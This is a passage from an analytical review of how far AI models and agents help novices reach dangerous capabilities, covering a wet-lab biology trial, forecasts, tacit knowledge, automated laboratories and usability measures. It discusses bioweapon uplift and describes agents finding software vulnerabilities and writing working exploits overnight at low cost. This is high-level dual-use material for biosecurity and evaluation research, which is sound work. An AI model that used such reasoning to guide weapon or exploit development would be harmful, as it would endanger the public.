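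The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even the top of the interval is well below the tenfold rise used earlier to illustrate the population argument.

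The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. A larger share of the AI group completed every step except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary reports a higher share at 16 of 17 steps.) These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who passes a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into a finished result.

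The internet group's 6.6% is also informative, because experts had disagreed strongly about how much novices could do in a laboratory at all, as METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial, notes. But the figure is not an estimate of the chance of carrying out an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let people do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project.

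### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller experiment gave a more favourable result for AI, but it is weak evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with wet laboratory experience, who had three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time by chance.

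After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The total for the internet group is unclear, because *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives it as three but describes only one additional success, which would make two. Biologists also helped participants in both groups who were stuck, so some of the successes may owe more to that help than to ChatGPT or the internet.

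The pilot was most useful for showing how the help went wrong. In preparatory sessions, the voice and video version of ChatGPT repeatedly referred to a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which worked in text, and the problem seemed to go away. Participants then complained that the answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed the work down. A novice can easily notice that a button is missing, but has no similar warning when a model recommends the wrong piece of DNA.

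### What forecasters expected

Before Active Site had its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | With AI |
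|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. They knew the work best, but they greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, and this accounts for most of their error. Their view of how much AI would add was not far from the best estimate available. Their median forecast for novices with AI was only 1.3 times their median for novices without it, close to the ratio of 1.42 that Active Site later estimated for a typical task. The ratio for all the forecasters was more than 2.

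The result changed the forecasters' opinions of the danger only slightly. They had also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it alone and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median was 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the original median, which makes sense if the forecasters think that lack of motive or materials and other obstacles also stop people.

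### Missing tacit knowledge

Participants' opinions of their sources give some support to the view that practical know-how is the main barrier. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source, ahead of any single model. A video can show sterile technique or what healthy cells look like, which are hard to describe in text. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models and not just frustrated by the work.

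The rating for YouTube is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants compared it with each model separately. People with AI used the models more often than any one website.

The pattern across tasks also fits badly with tacit knowledge as the main cause. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet managed it, and the AI group's lead was larger on this task than on any other. The AI group did slightly worse on cloning, which starts with analysis on a screen, where a language model ought to be most useful. If hands-on skill had been the main obstacle, we would expect AI to help more with cloning than with cell culture.

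SecureBio published a broader attack on the idea in October 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. In it, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol and recognise common problems takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to local conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but claim that the simplest routes to biological misuse don't require it.

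They support the claim with the number of people who already have basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year compete in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work. But most of those people had teachers who could correct a mistake on the spot, and someone working in secret would have no such teacher.

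The trial is a better test, and it supports part of the argument. Most of its participants learned to keep human cells alive within eight weeks, without a teacher. Far fewer produced the virus, even though the researchers supplied the DNA for it. Jia and colleagues could reply that eight weeks is short, or that many routes to harm are simpler than building a virus from its sequence. Turner (2026), in *October 2026 links*, quotes them as saying they don't claim that basic skills immediately equip anyone to develop a biological weapon.

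No critic appears to have published a direct reply to SecureBio, but the opposing case was already in print. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* had argued that an attacker needs a deep understanding of laboratory work, and the Active Site researchers suggest that demonstration may convey such skills better than text. In another passage that Turner quotes, Jia and colleagues say that laboratory skills were not what held back past novices who tried to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda had trained scientists in charge and still failed, which fits the claim that they did not lack basic skill but also suggests that basic skill is not enough.

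Brent and McKelvey doubted the barrier before SecureBio did. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute this, because its participants were paid volunteers doing harmless tasks, but it does make it harder to believe that the models of that year would have taken an ordinary beginner most of the way to a biological weapon.

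### Weak elicitation

Perhaps the models had the right answers and the novices didn't know how to get them. METR says trials of this kind measure both the most a model can do and how well participants can use it. Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using language models, and people in the AI group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Some hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault.

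In cell culture, at least, neither the number of tokens nor the number of images predicted success. If poor use of the models had been the main problem, one might expect the people who used them most to do best.

This evidence against weak elicitation is quite weak. The researchers could only examine cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. Their estimate for heavier use was an odds ratio of 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so the data are compatible with a large benefit as well as with none. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking. Token counts measure only how much someone wrote, and one question that includes the relevant facts may help more than a hundred vague ones.

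Newer models can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' actual decisions. When given a one-sentence hint, the models showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Novices usually can't supply such a hint, so part of a model's skill may be available only to people who already know roughly what the answer is. However, LabBench included no novices, and it tested a harder kind of judgement than Active Site's participants needed for most of their tasks.

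### Wrong advice

In Active Site's original figures for the cloning task, 60 of the 77 people with AI asked for materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so it seemed that the other 44 had started with a sound plan and then failed at the physical work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, came to a different conclusion. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they used the trial's records, participants' conversations with the models and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants had done. They concentrated on choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to assemble them, a part of cloning that people can do entirely on a screen. Many participants recorded as correct had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones, so the researchers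 reclassified everyone by what they had used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People with AI who got this far | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable assembly method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 31 followed a plan that could not have worked, 17 never requested materials, and only 17 had a workable plan. Among people with a workable plan, 12 out of 29 (41%) succeeded, rather than the 12 out of 56 (21%) that the original figures implied.

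The 41% may be too high an estimate for everyone. People who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have made a different mistake later. Participants can also choose wrongly because they misread or ignore good advice, but in the transcripts the models made several consequential mistakes. The Active Site researchers had also reported that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

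The reclassification covers only the AI group, so it can't show how often people with the internet alone made the same mistakes. The two groups had about the same success rate in cloning, which suggests that the models' advice on this task helped beginners about as much as an ordinary web search. That would explain the lack of advantage from AI without implying that AI did any harm.

By a rough calculation, better advice might have doubled the number of people who completed the cloning task. If all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it. If completions of the core sequence had also doubled, about eight people with AI would have finished it, or just over 10%, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That difference would still not have been statistically significant in a trial of this size, and 10% is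 well below the 27% that forecasters expected.

Only 18% of the AI group managed virus production, so perfect advice about cloning could not have raised completion of the whole sequence above 18%. Mistaken advice may also have contributed to failures in virus production, but we can't tell from the cloning figures. Wrong advice about DNA is therefore a good explanation for the lack of an advantage in cloning, but only a partial explanation for the low overall success rate.

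Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Other findings about language models have also become outdated quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes how Owen Queen and James Zou at Stanford checked 50 widely cited findings on 20 models. Most had failed or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. The forecasters who had seen Active Site's results were more cautious. Their median prediction for a repeat in 2026 was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core sequence, rising to 11% by 2030. They made those predictions before the transcript analysis came out, so 7% may be too low if the new models do give better advice on cloning.

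No one appears to have published such a repeat, so the evidence shows an improvement only in answers, not in what novices achieve. It would also help if a team with no stake in the dispute checked the reclassification, because SecureBio published both this analysis and the article against the tacit knowledge barrier, and Mak is an author of both.

### Raw skill or accessibility?

If the models would have given the same wrong advice to an expert, the trial exposed a lack of raw skill that benchmarks had missed. METR points out that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Active Site had also chosen its models partly for their scores on a cloning benchmark. High scores on these tests and poor advice in the laboratory would mean that the benchmarks left out something the real task required,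 possibly the messiness of ordinary experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces 100 tasks based on raw data, warns that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily work.

But the 2025 models did worse with low-quality prompts, which suggests that accessibility was part of the problem. A model may choose the wrong DNA because it can't do the analysis, or because the user left out information it needed. To separate these causes, researchers could take the novices' questions from the transcripts and give the same 2025 models both the originals and versions that an expert had rewritten to include everything relevant. Mistakes that disappear with the expert's versions would be failures of accessibility, and the rest would be failures of raw skill. The comparison would also give an accessibility gap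 for this on-screen part of the work, which is impossible to calculate for the physical tasks because a chatbot can't do them alone.

The reason AI helped novices so little affects which warning signs evaluators should watch. If the model's raw skill is the limit, each better model can raise novices' chances, and a test of the model alone will detect the improvement if it uses realistic tasks. Such a test would not show novices getting better at eliciting the model's skill. If novices' hands-on skill is the limit, better written answers will help little, and the important change would be a tool that teaches by demonstration. The Active Site researchers mention augmented reality, which displays guidance over what a person sees, as one candidate.

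The role of tacit knowledge also affects where to put safeguards. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), say that if tacit knowledge really were an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity should focus more on insiders who already have the skills. They say it should also pay more attention to AI agents that misuse contract research companies or remotely operated laboratories, which would let someone get the physical work done without learning to do it.

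## How do scaffolds and agents change who can use a capability?

Scaffolds and agents already let some people get expert results in fields they know little about, most clearly when the whole task is done on a computer. A scaffold can help the model achieve more and reduce what the user has to know. Many scaffolds do both, but the two effects can help different people.

In the notation used earlier, a scaffold is part of the interface i. Suppose an expert using a model in a chat window scores 60% on a task and a novice scores 20%. A powerful scaffold that is hard to set up might raise the expert to 80% and leave the novice at 20%. A simple scaffold that plans the work for its user might leave the expert at 60% and raise the novice to 50%. A raw-skill test would show a 20-point improvement from the powerful scaffold and none from the simple one, even though only the simple one helped the novice.

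### Higher scores from the same model

An early demonstration that scaffolds raise scores came from software repair. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a small set of commands for searching, reading and editing files, designed for a model rather than a person. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of 300 real programming problems with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line.

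The setup still matters for current models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The test requires a model to work out how unfamiliar game-like environments operate. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A novice would benefit from the extra 30 points if the developer built the better setup into a product, but not if users had to build it themselves, because that takes skill.

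Differences between scaffolds can also affect comparisons between models. In LabBench, the test of laboratory decisions, Reilly and colleagues ran each agent in its own developer's scaffold, so the scores measure the model and scaffold together.

Sometimes a scaffold determines whether a model's answer is usable. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, an automated laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where several agents plan and run molecular biology experiments. Without descriptions of the instruments, the agent that writes the control code produced only an outline that no machine could run. With the descriptions, it wrote working code for the robotic arm, the pipettes and the other equipment.

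### What the user no longer has to do

A chatbot user gets advice and has to do the rest of the work, but an agent can do much of that work too, as AutoDNA shows.

| Job | With a chatbot | In AutoDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The user asks for a method and decides whether it fits the goal | One agent drafts procedures, another searches the literature, and another rules out procedures that need missing materials |
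| Choosing tools | The user finds out which equipment and settings to use | An agent selects instruments and writes the code to run them |
| Checking | The user looks for mistakes in the method and interprets the result | One agent corrects faults in the code and another validates the results |
| Retrying | The user describes what went wrong and asks again | An agent suggests why a result was poor, and the planning agent revises the procedure |

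In one demonstration, AutoDNA tested eight samples for particular genetic sequences. The agents closed the tubes before heating them, without being instructed to. They also found that their own code left out a step, an error that would have made the instruments measure empty containers. A novice could easily have left the tubes open or missed the step. AutoDNA identified the same positive samples as a person doing the test by hand.

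An agent's clearest advantage over a person is in retrying, because it doesn't get bored or discouraged. In another demonstration, AutoDNA's agents revised a procedure for making DNA over five rounds and raised the yield of each step from 93% to about 98%. They stopped when the last change made the process faster but slightly lowered the yield. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins and cut the cost by about 40% compared with the previous best, according to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). Automation on this scale raises what the model can achieve as well as saving the user work.

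The requests in AutoDNA's demonstrations required very different amounts of knowledge. For the genetic test, the user named the laboratory technique, said how often to take measurements and gave the reading above which a sample was positive, none of which someone with no training would have known. For data storage, the user only had to ask the system to store a quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA. An interface that accepts ordinary language can therefore still require technical knowledge, depending on how much of the goal the user has to specify.

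### Outsiders with expert results

Carter Church, an AI engineer at an American cybersecurity company, used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model took six hours, and Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). Starting from one blurry scan, Astra transcribed the symbols, analysed the cipher, wrote programs and compared the result with historical sources (DeepTech, *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开*, 2026). Transcription and code-breaking normally require different specialists (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026).

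Church was new to code-breaking but not to AI, so this case doesn't show what a newcomer to both could do. He also asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, to verify the answer. Other people have had similar success. Tomokiyo said in October that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. But a decoded letter is unusually easy to check, because a wrong solution usually produces nonsense and historians can compare the troop positions in a correct one with other records.

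Gene editing is a harder test because someone has to carry out the plan in a wet laboratory. *CRISPR-GPT* presents an agent for designing experiments with CRISPR, a method of changing genes or turning them on or off. A Stanford student used it to turn off several genes in lung cancer cells on his first attempt. Stanford University (2025) says this usually takes lengthy trial and error. The student had limited experience with gene editing and only one summer to get results, according to Drug Discovery News' *Can AI take the guesswork out of CRISPR*. The journalist Murigi reports that in two demonstrations, junior researchers turned off four genes in lung cancer cells and activated two in melanoma cells.

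These successes show that a less experienced researcher can carry out an agent's plan by hand, but not how much the agent contributed. The student also had equipment and experienced colleagues nearby in the laboratory of Le Cong, the study's senior author. A fair test would compare many such students with and without CRISPR-GPT, as Active Site did with novices and chatbots.

CRISPR-GPT's developers meant its most automatic mode for advanced researchers. Users can type a request in their own words, and the agent splits it into tasks, works out which depend on others and carries them out. It explains its decisions so that the user can monitor and adjust them. An expert can use those explanations to catch a bad plan, but a novice may not know enough to recognize one.

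The strongest evidence that agents can replace a user's skill comes from computer security. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Claude Mythos Preview to find serious software flaws overnight. By morning they had a complete, working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw). But the engineers were professionals at a technology company, so they probably knew how to set up the model and describe the task. We also can't calculate a success rate from a few reported successes.

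Anthropic used a simple scaffold in its own search for software flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check possible flaws, and wrote a report if it found one. Another agent then reviewed the reports to remove trivial findings. Almost none of these steps required the person who started the search to know where a flaw might be.

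Much of the change seems to have come from the model, since Anthropic had used the same scaffold in earlier searches. In an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the number of Mythos attempts at 250, which makes its success rate 72%. A more capable model can therefore increase accessibility even if its interface stays the same, because users need less expertise when they rarely have to correct its mistakes.

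### The people behind an automated laboratory

Nature published the AutoDNA study on 4 November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that the system carried out 11,382 hardware operations in the data storage demonstration. Wu and colleagues described an earlier version of the demonstration in 2025. It used 25 instruments and took almost seven days to write 46 bytes of text into DNA and read them back. People replenished the materials, and the agents handled the rest of that run.

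The user didn't need to know how to operate any of these instruments, but the published study still relied on other people who knew how. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the materials, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals, and Turner notes that the study doesn't measure how much a novice would gain.

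AutoDNA thus moves much of the necessary expertise from the person making the request to the staff who run the laboratory. A novice needs access to such a laboratory, not just the software, to benefit from that expertise. Commercial services could offer the same arrangement to many more people. In February, Ginkgo let visitors to a laboratory automation conference type requests in plain language instead of programming the robots, and by the afternoon its laboratory was running dozens of experiments at once, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The visitors were not representative of the public, however.

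Preparing a robot for a new experiment is slow without an AI agent. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an agent called AutoLabs to translate a scientist's goals into instructions for the lab's robots, as PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) explains. An agent like this removes a barrier for people who have a robot, but anyone else still needs to get access to one.

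When users depend on a shared laboratory, its operators also have a chance to stop dangerous work. AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it, which can catch an attempt to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument but doesn't assess whether the experiment is dangerous. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou recommends screening proposed experiments before they start. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, told Nature that the laboratory would need a biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and a way to pause experiments.

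### What agents still get wrong in the laboratory

An agent that takes over the checking can help a novice only if it notices its own mistakes. OpenAI released BioBasicsBench on 6 November 2026 to test this kind of judgement in routine laboratory work. It worked with the enzyme design company Ligo to make 100 tasks from real experiments, using material such as microscope images, photographs of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. The agent has to interpret the data, notice errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

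DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, when allowed a lot of reasoning, earned 66.7% of the available points on average, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's remaining errors would ruin an experiment. In one task, it correctly distinguished two patterns in an image but matched them to the wrong samples and then selected the wrong colony. In another, it overlooked some colonies, counted empty spaces as colonies and gave a total about 12% too high. OpenAI warns that the higher score doesn't mean the model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory.

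An experienced biologist might catch mistakes like these by glancing at the plate. A novice who gave the agent the job because they couldn't read the plate would probably accept the answer. BioBasicsBench tests only the agent, so it can't show how often novices would accept its mistakes.

Another benchmark, AI Scientists' Last Exam, connected seven models to real automated laboratories and ran 4,079 experiments. Machines carried out each experiment a model chose, and the model used the measurements to choose the next. The tasks involved harmless chemistry, such as mixing solutions to match a colour. In the hardest mixing task, none of the 54 runs met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 out of 100 for optimisation in simulation but 16.46 with real equipment.

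The organisers also introduced a hidden fault in the equipment that measured out liquids. The models got back to the target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. Gemini, which had the best optimisation score, failed in all three of its runs. Claude detected that an old recipe now gave a different result but kept combining measurements from before and after the fault, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi detected the change but attributed it to noise. People who maintain equipment learn to suspect this sort of problem, and some of what they learn is tacit.

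These results are a reason to be cautious about simulated laboratories. In Sequitur Research's simulated workflow, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, according to the system card passage Turner quotes. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would indicate a worrying level of uplift. A high score would show that the agent could manage the project in simulation, but it could overestimate what the agent would achieve with real equipment, and would be an even less reliable guide to what a novice would achieve in a garage.

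### Does the accessibility gap close?

The accessibility gap should almost disappear for the part of a task that an agent completes by itself. If a one-sentence request is enough, the tester and the novice will type much the same thing. Uplift is then almost the whole difference between the performance of the model alone and that of novices with older tools, and any further gain in the model's raw skill would improve novices' performance by nearly as much.

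But a score for the model alone leaves out the work that testers do before and after the run. In the earlier example, a person with a 0.8 chance of passing each of five steps had a 33% chance of passing them all. Suppose an agent guarantees success at three of those steps: asking the right question, judging the answer and acting on it. The chance rises to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), because the user still has to obtain the agent and operate it. If only 40% of people manage to install the agent, the overall chance is 32% (0.4 × 0.8), and the novice is no better off than with the chat window.

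Setup is probably the least durable of these barriers, because one skilled person can remove it for others. RAND's researchers thought some non-technical people would find Claude Code daunting to install, but a developer can turn a program like that into an ordinary app. A criminal can also do the setup and sell the result, as Storm-2139 did with its image service.

Cost matters more when an agent succeeds by making many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If each run cost $20 and had a one in a thousand chance of finding the most serious flaw, someone with $1,000 could afford 50 runs and would have about a 5% chance of finding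 it. The real chance could be higher, because Anthropic's agents started with the most promising files. Even $20,000 is within the $30,000 budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice, so cost would discourage casual users more than determined ones.

Results are easier to judge in some fields than in others. For the type of flaw Anthropic looked for, a standard tool can automatically confirm that a reported bug is real, but judging its severity takes more expertise. Professional contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they checked for Anthropic. Help Net Security discusses a separate set of 27 findings, in which the model rated 14 incorrectly, 13 of them too severely. The findings in the two sets may have been selected and rated differently, so the results can't be combined into a single error rate. Exaggerated ratings waste network defenders'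 time, but an attacker with a working exploit may not care about the rating and can test the exploit on a copy of the program.

Someone also has to choose the goal. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards and to write short, open-ended prompts, as a person without specialist knowledge might when looking for ideas. Turner quotes the experts' conclusion that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new biological threats. However, the test used experts pretending to be novices, and it concerned new threats. A novice who wanted to copy a known threat would need far fewer new ideas from the model.

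Physical work remains the largest barrier for biological tasks. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems that affect experiments even when agents run them, including contamination, mixed-up samples and failures that nobody notices at the time. Someone working at home with an agent would face the same problems with worse equipment, and would also have to do the manual work. Sending the work to an automated laboratory would avoid much of that, but its operators could ask what the experiment was for.

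## What can usability research measure?

Usability research can measure much of what a raw-skill test leaves out, including whether people finish a task, how much time and effort they spend, and whether they notice mistakes. Measures of how people feel about a tool are less useful for dangerous tasks, because someone determined to cause harm may put up with a tool they dislike.

### The ISO definition

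The standard definition of usability comes from ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), also called ISO 9241-11. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, confirmed it in 2023, so it is still current. Usability, in this definition, is how far particular users can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a particular context:

- Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals.
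- Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials they use in relation to the results.
- Satisfaction is how far users' physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

The context includes the users, their goals and tasks, the resources they have, and their technical, physical and social surroundings. ISO stresses that usability is not a property of the product. The same program can be usable for an accountant but not for a teenager. Similarly, the score S(u, m, i) depends on the user and the interface as well as the model.

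ISO defines "accessibility" differently, as the extent to which people with the widest range of needs and abilities can use a product. The accessibility of a dangerous capability concerns people with a given level of skill, time and budget, so it is closer to what ISO calls usability.

Designers normally try to make a product both more usable and less harmful. When the user's goal is harmful, however, a more usable product does more harm, so evaluators also have to interpret high usability as a sign of greater danger.

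ISO's three components leave out learnability and the handling of errors, which both matter for novices. Nielsen includes them in *What Is Usability?* and says that the importance of each component depends on the users and the context. Learnability might matter most for a cash machine or a museum information kiosk. *Notes from Jakob Nielsen Online* describes learnability as how easily people manage basic tasks the first time they encounter a design. For errors, it considers how many users make, how severe they are and how easily users recover from them.

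### From usability to dangerous capability

Each of these five components has a counterpart in a dangerous capability evaluation.

| Component | In ordinary software | In a dangerous capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Users finish the task correctly | Completion rate among novices |
| Efficiency | Users spend little time, effort and money | Time and cost per success |
| Learnability | New users soon manage the basic tasks | Hours of practice novices need before they succeed |
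| Error recovery | Users notice mistakes and fix them | Share of the model's wrong answers that users catch |
| Satisfaction | Users are happy with the software | Ratings of ease, effort and frustration |

The completion rate is the simplest measure, but it is not very informative when almost everyone fails. Active Site therefore also recorded an intermediate milestone for each task in its laboratory trial, which helps to show where people get stuck. In RNA quantification, 18% of people with AI and 9% of those with only the internet reached the milestone, while 10% and 7% finished the task (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Neither difference was statistically significant.

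Time to success is hard to measure because an average over the people who succeeded ignores everyone who failed. One solution is to find the day by which half of the whole group had succeeded. For cell culture in the same trial, that was day 31 for the group with AI and day 45 for the group without it. The six-day advantage reported earlier comes from the same data, but it is an average over the whole study that treats people who hadn't succeeded as still trying. Molecular cloning has no such day because fewer than one in five people succeeded.

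Time per success is the total time everyone spent on attempts divided by the number of successes. Active Site's participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average. If attendance was the same in both groups, the 77 people with AI spent about 11,400 hours in the laboratory and completed the core sequence four times, or about 2,850 hours per completion. The internet group spent about 11,250 hours on five completions, or 2,250 hours each. These hours include work on the other two tasks. One more completion with AI would have reduced that group's time per completion to about 2,280 hours, so the measure is very unstable when successes are rare.

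Researchers can measure learnability by letting people practise and recording how their success rate rises with hours of practice. The number of attempts people need is a cruder substitute. Active Site's participants typically needed five attempts at micropipetting with AI and eight without it, and three attempts at cell culture with AI and four without it. Calendar days would be a poor measure of practice here because some of that time is spent waiting for cells to grow.

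Measuring error recovery requires counting both the wrong answers a user catches and the right answers they reject. Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly. Its user catches 15 of the 30 wrong answers and corrects 10 of them, but also replaces 10 right answers with wrong ones. The user has caught half of the model's errors but still ends up with 70 right answers (70 − 10 + 10), the same as someone who copied every answer.

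### Sound encryption that beginners couldn't use

The classic example of capability without usability is PGP 5.0, an email encryption program tested in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999). It encrypted messages so that only the recipient could read them, and signed them so that the recipient could check who sent them. It had an attractive graphical interface with a button for each operation, and its makers advertised it as making cryptography "accessible for novice computer users".

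The twelve participants were used to email but new to security. According to Kafura's *Usability Studies* (2009), they had 90 minutes to send sensitive information about a political campaign to five other people by encrypted email. Sheng and colleagues, who studied PGP again some years later, report that only four participants signed and encrypted a message correctly. Three participants accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. According to Frazee's summary, also called *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, two of them noticed immediately, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically.

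ISO calls this kind of failure a use error and notes that users may be unaware of it. ISO avoids the term "user error" because it implies that the user is to blame.

If we count experts' success rate with PGP as 100%, the accessibility gap was about 67 percentage points. Because the sample was only twelve people, the 95% interval for the success rate is wide, from about 14% to 61%. But even 61% would be a poor result for a program sold to ordinary email users, and testing the encryption alone would not have revealed the problem.

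Researchers disagree about why participants had trouble with PGP. Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface for several of the problems. For example, an ordinary key both locks and unlocks a door, but PGP encrypts with one key and decrypts with another, and its pictures of keys and locks didn't make this clear. Sheng and colleagues report that Garfinkel instead blamed PGP's underlying system for certifying keys. Kafura attributes the difficulties to participants' poor understanding of how public and private keys work.

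The same disagreement could arise over a dangerous capability. Novices who fail because the controls are confusing may need only a clearer interface, but those who fail because they don't understand the method need software that does that part of the work for them, as an agent might.

PGP was still hard to use with a newer interface. BuzzFeed News describes a later study in which pairs of people tried to send each other encrypted messages with a program called Mailvelope. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those nine exchanged the keys they needed. All the participants expressed frustration, and one said that in real life they would have given up after five minutes and made a phone call.

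One weakness of the comparison with dangerous capabilities is that the users have different goals. Whitten and Tygar point out that security is usually a secondary goal, because people want to send an email, not manage their keys. For someone trying to build a weapon, the difficult task is the main goal, so they are more likely to read the manual. The PGP results therefore probably exaggerate how badly a determined attacker would do with equally awkward software.

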